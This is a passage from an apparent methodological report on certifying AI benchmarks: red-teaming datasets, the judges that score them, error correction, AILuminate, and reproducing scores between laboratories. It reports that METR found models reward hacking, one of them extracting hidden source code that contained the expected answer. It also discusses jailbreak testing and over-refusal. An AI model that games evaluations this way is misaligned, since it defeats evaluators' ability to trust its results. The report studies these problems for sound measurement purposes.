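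Part of this apparent favouritism may be accurate judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model is often right to prefer its own answer to a weaker model's, and that early studies did not separate this from bias. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives an example from an audit of whether models reached correct answers by improper shortcuts. GPT-5.2 was harder on itself than the two other auditors were, flagging 35.3% of its own solutions when they flagged only 21.6% of them. Its rate looks lenient only when compared with the 41.9% of other models' solutions that it flagged.

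That audit still barred models from judging their own solutions, even though panels that included the solution's own model agreed more often. Replacing that model with a weaker outside model lowered agreement to 72.7%, below the 75.4% that two outside models reached without a third. A certifier that excluded every model a benchmark grades would face the same problem on a larger scale, because nearly all the strongest models are graded on the well-known benchmarks.

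Using models from several developers partly solves this problem. BenchGuard's five models, from three companies, together found 20 of the 24 issues in BIXBench. Only 11 issues were found by three or more models, so the models often overlooked different things. But all five missed one ambiguous definition, and *Chain-of-Models* (2026) warns that a panel can share blind spots when its members have the same bias.

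Defenders of AI audits can also reply that an expert makes the final decision and that each finding cites lines anyone can check. These safeguards work well against unfair complaints but do little about defects the model misses, because the expert reviews only what the model flags. To find missed defects, people would have to check a random sample that includes items no model flagged.

A certifier can also test for favouritism by checking whether the auditor's own family of models gains more than others once the flagged items are corrected. In the published scores for HLE-Verified, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 percentage points across the whole benchmark, and the six models from other developers gained between 7.8 and 11.5. On the questions whose wording or answer the experts had revised, it gained 34.3 points and the others between 29.9 and 39.6, so the revisions do not appear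 to have favoured Alibaba's model.

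## Checking red-teaming datasets and the judges that score them

An auditor of SWE-bench Verified can run the hidden tests on a correct repair and see whether it passes. A red-teaming dataset has no equivalent tests, because whether a reply counts as a failure depends on a policy that sets out what the system must not do and on a judge that applies it. A mistake in the request, the policy or the judge can change the attack success rate.

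Developers can also train a model to refuse requests that they have seen, so a low attack success rate on a public dataset may only show that the model has met it before. MLCommons took the 1,200 plain requests in its 2025 jailbreak benchmark from a public set, so some of the models it tested may have trained on them. (A jailbreak is an input meant to get past a model's safeguards.)

The content can also be dangerous to circulate. OpenAI could publish the fault in pylint-4551 for anyone to check, but a certifier who found a fault in a request about nerve agents could hardly publish the request. In *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) withheld the attacks they used and the names of the papers they took them from, but described the attacks privately to the owners of the systems they tested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested only open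 models, partly because submitting harmful queries to commercial ones often got accounts suspended.

### What to check in the requests

A certifier would first check whether a full answer to each request would break the stated policy. Chouldechova and colleagues re-read 160 requests from an earlier study of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories in large AI providers' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, the judged success rate ranged from 31% to 52% across models and passed 80% in some categories. But one request asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven borderline ones and two that clearly would not. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5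 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. All six researchers who re-read the requests work at Microsoft, which sells AI systems that such tests grade, but the requests are public, so anyone can repeat the exercise.

This check needs a precise policy, and policies differ. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a retired test of 1,000 requests, notes that definitions of harm are "likely to differ between companies and platforms" and covers only harms that nearly everyone recognises. Labelling rules also differ. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. A policy that prohibited only replies posing a real danger would allow some of these. A certificate would therefore have to name the policy and its version.

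A certifier can count how many requests address each hazard on a published list. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of dangerous scientific requests, starts from official documents such as the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the US government's lists of dangerous pathogens, so an outsider can see which entries the dataset covers. Experts checked the hazards, and annotators then inspected all 2,400 harmful questions and 600 harmless ones. No treaty lists the forms that defamation or hate can take, so for those hazards the certifier would have to rely on a list drawn up by the dataset's makers or some other body.

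Coverage of languages other than English is thinner. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a public competition that drew more than 42,000 submissions in languages including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. Only about a tenth passed validation, so a dataset that accepted such submissions unchecked could be mostly unusable.

*Intent Laundering* (2026) found far more near-identical requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used red-teaming datasets, than in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. AdvBench has only 520 requests. If ten of them are rewordings of the same request, a model that has learned to refuse it gets credit ten times. Duplicates also make margins of error unreliable, because the usual calculation treats each item as separate evidence. A certifier should count distinct requests and calculate margins of error from that number.

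*ATBench* (2026) contains 1,000 records of AI agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe. Two reviewers examined every record with its label, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only five labels, far fewer than the errors that auditors found in coding benchmarks. However, all the reviewers came from the team that built the dataset, and they were checking existing labels, which is easier to do carelessly than labelling from scratch. A certifier could ask outsiders to label a random sample without seeing the existing labels.

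High agreement between annotators can also mislead when violations are rare. Two physicians independently scored 300 replies for *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on medical AI, and agreed on whether a reply was harmful 97.3% of the time. The reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.62 out of a possible 1. If each physician had flagged 4% of replies at random, they would still have agreed about 92% of the time.

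Red-teaming datasets need harmless requests as controls, because a system that refuses everything never commits a violation. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its roughly 1,010 adversarial requests, on subjects such as weapons and terrorism, with a harmless one, and reports separate scores for harmful content and over-refusal. A certifier would check that the controls are harmless and that they resemble the harmful requests. A question about baking bread, for example, would not help measure over-refusal, because no model refuses it.

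Some questions fit neither group. FedScoop reports that DualChem asks realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It also reports that models' ratings of the questions' severity differed significantly from experts' ratings. A yes/no label would be wrong for many such questions. The certifier would need severity ratings from several experts and a record of how much they disagreed.

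### Correcting for a judge's errors

The formula that relates reviewers' flags to the true rate of defects works for judges too, with violations in place of defects. Suppose that a judge is right about 90% of violating replies and 90% of harmless ones, and reports an attack success rate of 20%. Then

true rate = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.125

Of every 1,000 replies, 125 are violations, and the judge catches about 112 of them. It also wrongly flags about 88 of the 875 harmless replies, so 44% of the 200 reported successes are false positives. The judge's errors also make progress look smaller. If the developer halves the true violation rate to 6.25%, the reported rate falls only from 20% to 15%, and a system with no violations would still score about 10%.

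The correction depends heavily on how precisely the certifier knows the judge's error rates. If the judge wrongly flagged 10 of 100 harmless replies in a validation test, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 5.5% to 17%. Even if the certifier knew exactly how often the judge misses successful attacks, the corrected attack success rate could be from about 4% to 17%. If the test had 1,000 harmless replies and the judge wrongly flagged the same share, the corrected rate would be between 10% and 14%.

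A tester can avoid borrowing error rates from another dataset by having people label two random samples, one of replies that the judge flagged and one of replies that it passed. In the example above, people would find violations in about 56% of the flagged replies and 1.6% of the rest, so the estimated overall rate is 0.2 × 56% + 0.8 × 1.6%, or 12.5% again. Testers may be tempted to skip the second sample because nearly all of it is harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* omitted it to save money and labelled only replies that a first judge had flagged, so the study is good evidence about false alarms but can't show how much harm that judge missed.

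### How judges perform

Goel and colleagues tested five candidate judges on 921 items with known verdicts. The last column below shows the formula's result for a system with a true failure rate of 10%.

| Candidate judge | Violations missed | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Rate it would report for a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 35% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 3% |
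| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 77% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 18% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 23% |

They chose the first because they consider a missed violation worse than a false alarm, but they acknowledge that its accuracy is lower than they would accept in a finished version of the benchmark.

These error rates don't hold for all the replies that the judge graded. Across 39 models, it flagged an average of 20.1% of replies to plain requests. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of harmless replies should flag more than 20.1% even if every reply is harmless, so correcting for its errors gives a negative rate of harmful replies. This is probably because Goel and colleagues measured the errors on jailbreak attempts, and the judge wrongly flags fewer replies to plain requests. Part of the benchmark's main result, an average gap of 19.8 percentage points between jailbreak attempts and plain requests, may therefore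 come from the judge rather than the models.

Other studies have found that judges' errors depend on the kind of reply. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of models' answers, and the share of harmful answers a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at spotting explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A single error rate for a whole dataset could therefore hide that a judge is nearly useless for one of the dataset's hazards.

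In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, one judge missed between 14 and 20 violations for every false alarm. Adding examples to its instructions reduced this to about five. Another judge's built-in safety filter stopped it from grading many replies, and a disproportionate share of those were violations. If a tester drops the ungraded replies, the system under test looks safer than it is.

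Researchers who validate their own judges sometimes misinterpret the results. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts labelled 270 replies, and the judge missed 26 violations and wrongly flagged 10 harmless replies. The paper reports these errors as 9.6% and 3.7% of all replies and concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds. But the sample had far fewer harmless replies than violations, so the judge missed about 13% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless replies. A judge with these error rates understates the true attack success rate only when more than half of the replies are violations. It would report a true rate of 20% as about 28%.

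*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a safeguard for models that process speech, had people check 500 of its judge's verdicts. The judge had missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones as unsafe. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. A model that gives reasons for refusing could therefore score worse with such a judge than one that only refuses.

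*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most discouraging results. Human labellers found 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, and once gives the total as 6,442.) The team then tested four widely used judges on a balanced selection. The judges performed poorly even after the team changed the threshold for calling a reply harmful. On one model's replies, JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

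Using a panel of judges didn't help much either. On some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One judge was right only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong, so the judges' mistakes overlapped heavily. A certifier therefore needs human labels and can't treat agreement between judges as validation.

The team also selected the 41 requests that judges scored most accurately, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Filtering a dataset this way would make it easier to certify but remove the subtle harms, such as propaganda, that judges are worst at recognising.

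### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the measurements are valid. Rates in published studies often fail the first condition because testers count attempts differently. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an established one. The testers had generated one reply per request for the established method, but 392 per request for the new one, keeping the reply that looked most harmful. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

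To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times and counted a success if any reply violated the policy. The success rate was 83%, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in an earlier study, which used the same model but a slightly different judge.

There is no standard way to convert a one-attempt failure rate into a many-attempt rate. Suppose two systems each fail 10% of the time on a single attempt. The first always fails on one request in ten and never on the others, so after 50 attempts at each request it has still failed on only 10% of requests. The second has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, so after 50 attempts it will have failed at least once on more than 99% of requests.

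Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes tests with up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

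Using the same judge for every system does not guarantee that their failure rates are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies, so the measured failure rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies, so the measured rate is 60%. A buyer would wrongly conclude that the first system is safer. The researchers recommend that testers report the judge's errors separately for each system and each jailbreaking method, which few studies do.

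Goel and colleagues gave equal weight to every attack in their benchmark, but two had a large effect and one had almost none. Adding weak attacks to an equally weighted benchmark makes every system look safer. MLCommons (2026) has since published a method that begins with a classification of attacks, which a certifier could use to check a benchmark's mix.

Two trackers launched in 2026 use very different measures. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, publishes the share of cases in which attackers compromise a model "within 15 attacks", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The research nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack only if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons, and reports what it costs to find one. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold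 Gap* (2026), reasonably compares models with one another on this measure, but its figures should not be compared with Gray Swan's.

Sample size is another limit, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) focuses on cases where violations are rare. Even with a perfect judge, 100 refusals in a row show only that a system's failure rate on such requests is probably below 3%.

None of this applies to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, because one confirmed violation proves that a system can fail, whatever the dataset or the number of attempts.

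### AILuminate

MLCommons and the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean nonprofit, built AILuminate, a safety benchmark that addresses several of these problems. MLCommons released version 1.0 on 4 December 2024 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains how the benchmark works.

The benchmark has a written policy for 12 hazards, including violent crimes, privacy and suicide. A reply may contain information about violent crime but must not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. Characters in a story may say things that the system itself may not, and annotators who can't decide whether a reply is harmful should send it for further review. Such specific rules make it easier for annotators to agree, but they can also leave out important harms. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, annotators check only whether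 a reply that gives advice has a disclaimer, not whether the advice is right, so bad medical advice can pass.

MLCommons bought the requests from three suppliers. It considered more than 25 candidates, invited six to submit full proposals and interviewed them. Six of its members scored the proposals, and a seventh ran the process without scoring. The chosen suppliers wrote roughly equal numbers of requests, spread evenly over the hazards. The requests had to be new. Suppliers could write variations on one idea but could not submit essentially the same request twice. Half of the requests are written as if by naive users, and half as if by users who know a little about AI safeguards.

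MLCommons then drew two sets of 12,000 requests from the same pool, each with 1,000 requests per hazard. Developers can practise on one set, a tenth of which is public. MLCommons keeps the other secret and uses it for the official grades. Because every hazard has the same number of requests, defamation counts as much toward the overall grade as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 requests for realism across four languages, so they read at most 750 in total. A random sample of that size is large enough to support a strict limit on defects. But the volunteers checked for realism, and a realistic request may still be one that any system could answer safely. Ghosh and colleagues report that the suppliers "generally satisfied" the checks, which included an analysis of how varied the requests were, but they give no pass mark.

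A panel of AI models judges the replies. MLCommons fine-tuned some of these models on replies to the practice requests. Three human raters had labelled each reply, and the majority decided its label. MLCommons keeps the exact models and the rule for combining their votes secret, because a developer who had the judge could use it to filter a system's replies and get a perfect score even if the system weren't perfectly safe. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring the judge's errors. MLCommons describes the judge's accuracy as "acceptable" on its website. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the panel to miss as few violations as possible and accept that it raises many false alarms as a result. They consider the judge the largest source of error in the grades.

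Each system gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. Most grades depend on the ratio of the system's share of violating replies to a reference share. MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (a measure of size) and using the worse of their two scores.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies violate the policy |
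| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit, which allows 12 violations in 12,000 requests. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 would find about 60 violations in a perfect system. Goel and colleagues graded 39 text models on the same scale with a different judge, and none reached Excellent. The other grades depend on the reference, so a system that stays the same can drop a grade when small open models improve.

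False alarms that affect every system equally push grades towards the middle, making unsafe systems look better and safe ones look worse. Comparing systems with a reference only partly corrects for this, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that it largely cancels out the false alarms because the judge makes the same mistakes on the reference models. Suppose the judge is correct 95% of the time on both violations and harmless replies, and the reference truly fails on 2% of requests. A system that fails on 8%, four times as many, should get a Poor. But the measured failure rates would be 6.8% for the reference and 12.2% for the system, a ratio of 1.8, which earns a Fair. A system that fails on 0.5% should get a Very Good but would get a Good.

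A certifier could check this by labelling a sample of replies from the reference models and from each graded system. The improvements Ghosh and colleagues want include more human ratings per reply and clearer instructions for annotators. They also asked a group at Stanford's psychiatry department to label replies about suicide, since ordinary annotators may miss signs of risk that a clinician would notice.

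The makers acknowledge other gaps in the benchmark. It tests one request and one reply at a time, its policy follows American norms, and MLCommons did not seek public comment on the policy. The requests are also fixed, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the system. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the French company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its requests from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adaptation. Scoring counts only violations, so a chatbot that refused all 12,000 requests would get the best possible result from an accurate judge.

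Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, similarly argues that single-turn benchmarks such as AILuminate understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on AILuminate version 1.0 to fix weaknesses found in version 0.5, and that many more emerged in the following months. By 2026, the AILuminate family had 59,624 test prompts and had been used to test 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. It now includes French and Chinese safety tests, whose requests and judges a certifier would have to validate separately from the English ones.

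## Reproducing a score in a second laboratory

Even a benchmark with sound items and an accurate judge can produce different scores in different laboratories, because it leaves many choices to the people who run it. A certifier therefore has to find out whether a second team, following the written instructions, would get the same score for the same model.

"Repeat", "reproduce" and "replicate" have distinct meanings here, though people use them loosely. A team repeats a score by running the same test again with the same set-up, which shows how much the score varies by chance. A second team reproduces it by running the same items from the first team's materials and instructions, which shows whether the first team wrote down everything that affects the score. A team replicates a finding by testing the same claim with new materials, for instance by writing 500 new repair tasks and checking whether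 the model that did better on SWE-bench Verified also does better on those. This shows whether the finding extends beyond the original items. A certificate for a batch of items needs evidence from repetition and reproduction, while replication is more a test of construct validity.

### What to fix and record

To make a score reproducible, the first team has to fix and record at least the following:

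- Items: the version of the benchmark, its checksum, and any items that the team skipped.
- Prompts: the exact text of every instruction, including the system prompt.
- Sampling settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, along with any other limits on that choice and the amount of reasoning the model may do.
- Scaffold: the full code and its version.
- Budget: the maximum number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the time limit, the number of attempts, and the rule for counting them.
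- Model and provider: the exact version of the model and the company that hosts it.
- Judge: its version, instructions and settings.
- Logs: everything the model received, did and returned, and every verdict of the judge.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep most of these records. It also warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, when a model should always pick the most likely word, partly because of how the provider groups requests for processing. Perfect records therefore don't guarantee identical results.

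Some records are too sensitive to publish. The Network's members met in Seoul in July 2026, and *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the papers they had written. It reports that Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold details of successful jailbreaks and of tests about biological or chemical weapons. A second laboratory would have to get those details privately.

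### How much each choice changes the score

Prompts and temperature affect scores less than one might expect, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four software libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the science test GPQA. Each library words its prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless presents the range as an effect of the settings.

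The scaffold matters much more for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. Both changes are larger than the 6-point rise in the best score over the six months before OpenAI's audit.

An agent's environment can also fail. Infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 items when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored from 67% to 71% on the full set.

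The hosting provider can matter most for open models, which many companies offer under the same name. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different providers. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with some and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and others refused requests that arrived too quickly. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to providers, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels, and no error message appeared.

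The provider gaps would have been smaller under a different counting rule. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong, whereas for its published results it normally repeats requests until the errors are gone. Marking them wrong makes sense for comparing providers. For measuring a model it does not, so a certifier should ask laboratories to report undelivered answers separately from wrong ones. (OpenRouter paid for the part of the experiment that ran on its platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.)

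Token budget has a large effect on agents' performance. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from UK AISI, tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about as much as the one before, and the gains had not levelled off at the highest budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. According to the institute, extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

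Two laboratories with identical logs can still report different scores if they treat cheating differently. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, or exploiting a shortcut in the test, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped crediting those successes.

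The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that this model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
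| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for more by hand, and several people then review the flagged runs. A second laboratory would need the same definition of cheating and reviewers who apply it the same way, so a certifier should check agreement between reviewers, as it would for a judge of harmful replies.

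### When two scores agree

Suppose that a model scores 70% on a 500-item benchmark. If someone had drawn the items at random from a much larger pool, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from the model's true pass rate on the whole pool) would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205

or about 2 percentage points. If two laboratories each drew their own 500 items, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be √2 times as large, about 3 points. They would differ by more than 5.7 points only about one time in twenty.

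However, a laboratory that reproduces a score uses the same items, so the luck of the draw affects both scores equally and cancels out. Only the variation between runs is left. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving item i in one run, the standard error of a run on n fixed items is

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

Items that the model always solves or never solves add nothing to this sum. Both kinds are common. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

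Suppose the model in the example always solves 300 of the 500 items, never solves 100, and solves the other 100 half the time. Its average score is 70%, but the standard error of a run is 1 point. The gap between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points and should exceed 2.8 points only one time in twenty. A certifier that used the 5.7-point figure would accept discrepancies up to about twice as large as chance could reasonably explain.

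Nobody knows the pᵢ in advance, so tolerances have to come from repeated runs. The Princeton University researchers ran each task five times and urged NIST to have evaluators report how much the results for each task vary. If both laboratories in the example ran the benchmark five times and averaged their scores, the standard error of the gap would fall to 0.63 points, and the tolerance to about 1.2. The formula assumes that chance affects each item independently, but a fault at the provider can spoil many items in the same run, so the runs should take place on several days.

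Finding no statistically significant difference between two scores does not show that they agree. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the scores that developers had published or endorsed for eight models. The developers' scores were on average 0.7 points higher, the largest gap was 2.8 points, and none of the gaps was significant. This is good evidence that those developers did not greatly inflate their scores. But Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the test would have missed any gap smaller than about 4 to 6 points. The errors are also about as large as 198 randomly drawn questions would produce, which suggests that they include variation from the choice of questions, even though both sides used the same ones. A tolerance based on repeated runs would have been stricter.

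A better rule is to set the largest acceptable gap beforehand and require the whole confidence interval for the gap to fall within it. Suppose the limit is 3 points and the measured gap is 1 point. With five runs in each laboratory, the interval is −0.2 to 2.2, so the scores agree. With one run each, it is −1.8 to 3.8, so the result is inconclusive. Under this rule, a laboratory can't pass by running too few tests to detect a difference.

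Some gaps between laboratories are much larger than the margin of error. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI got 55%, with a margin of 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the evaluation settings, but notes that those who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature, which makes the exact cause hard to find.

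The Network advises evaluators to compare early results with developers' scores and investigate large discrepancies, which is a sensible way to find a faulty provider. But an evaluator who keeps changing settings until the scores match has not confirmed the score independently. The certifier could require laboratories to test their equipment on a different benchmark and freeze their settings before they try to reproduce the score.

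### Accuracy on these items and accuracy on similar ones

Buyers usually care less about the 500 items than about the kind of work they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the items of the same kind that the set could have contained.

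Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy often have about the same best estimate, but their uncertainty differs. In the example above, more runs would bring the standard error for benchmark accuracy toward zero. The standard error for generalized accuracy would never fall below 1.8 points, because there would still be only 500 items. A 2-point lead over another model could therefore be real on the benchmark but weak evidence of which model is better at such work in general.

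Evaluators commonly calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. According to NIST's *New Report*, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. A certifier that used it to compare two laboratories would be too lenient, as in the 5.7-point example.

Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version,

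log-odds that model j solves item i = ability of model j − difficulty of item i

The analyst assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve, then uses repeated runs of several models to estimate the models' abilities and the spread of difficulties together. This separates the variation between items from the variation between runs on the same item. Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks, and it usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did.

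They also found that two tests with the same average score can differ in how consistently a model answers. The models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles. A model tended to get the same table problem right or wrong every time, and those problems varied more in difficulty. Its answers to the logic puzzles were more likely to change from one run to the next, so two laboratories would need more runs to agree on the logic score.

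Estimates of item difficulty can also help an auditor, since an item that strong models fail unexpectedly may be defective. On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for models. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong.

Mixed models give narrower intervals but need more assumptions about the data, although NIST says analysts can check some of them. Estimating generalized accuracy also requires treating the items as a random sample of the wider population. SWE-bench's items come from 12 Python projects, so even a correct interval for its generalized accuracy would apply to similar Python repairs, not to programming as a whole.

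### The joint testing exercises

Members of the International Network have run joint tests since November 2024, partly to see how much results depend on method. The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

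*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of the third exercise, which tested agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests, and other countries translated the tasks and checked the results in their own languages. France and Korea also ran variations. This part is therefore better evidence about AI judges than about reproduction. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two AI judges disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were more lenient than the annotators in most languages.

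In the other part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on Cybench and Intercode, two sets of hacking puzzles. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed one setting at a time.

Few changes made a significant difference. Higher temperatures lowered one model's scores but had little effect on the other's, possibly because the second model had tighter limits on its choice of words. New prompts had no significant effect. Removing a tool lowered scores only slightly, because the agents found workarounds, such as running Python through the command line. But one agent used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode without its Python tool, and with a smaller token budget it might have failed many more tasks.

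Seah and colleagues also found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. One would expect this if most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks in the benchmark, which extra attempts can't reduce. Extra attempts are still useful for comparing laboratories, because on Intercode one model had mixed results on 57% of the 79 tasks and the other on 49%.

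In the best test of reproduction, reported in June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea ran the same 12 scenarios on the same three models (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The scenarios were office tasks that gave the agent access to sensitive information, such as welcoming a new employee using files that contained a predecessor's passwords. Both institutes used the same scoring criteria and AI judge, but each built its own software. They ran each scenario ten times per model.

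The main result was the share of runs that met every criterion for correctness and for safety. Singapore's institute excluded runs that hit its step limit, which makes its percentages hard to compare with Korea's. The counts are easier to compare:

| Scenarios | Model | Fully correct and safe in Singapore's laboratory (of 60 runs) | Fully correct and safe in Korea's laboratory (of 60 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
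| Singapore's six | A | 10 | 9 |
| Singapore's six | B | 35 | 21 |
| Singapore's six | C | 14 | 16 |
| Korea's six | A | 12 | 12 |
| Korea's six | B | 20 | 19 |
| Korea's six | C | 10 | 11 |

Five of the six pairs are within two runs of each other, which is closer than chance alone would usually produce. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap is 23 percentage points, or at least 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Model B handled data safely in nearly every run in both places, so the gap came from correctness.

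Baek and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the gap, because they treated the differences between the two set-ups as part of the design. Several of these differences could explain it. Singapore's software alternated between the agent and an AI model that played the user, whereas in Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore used imitations of some services that Korea ran live. The limit was 60 steps in Singapore and 150 messages in Korea, and one step can contain several messages. A certifier with this result would have to swap these features one at a time until the gap closed.

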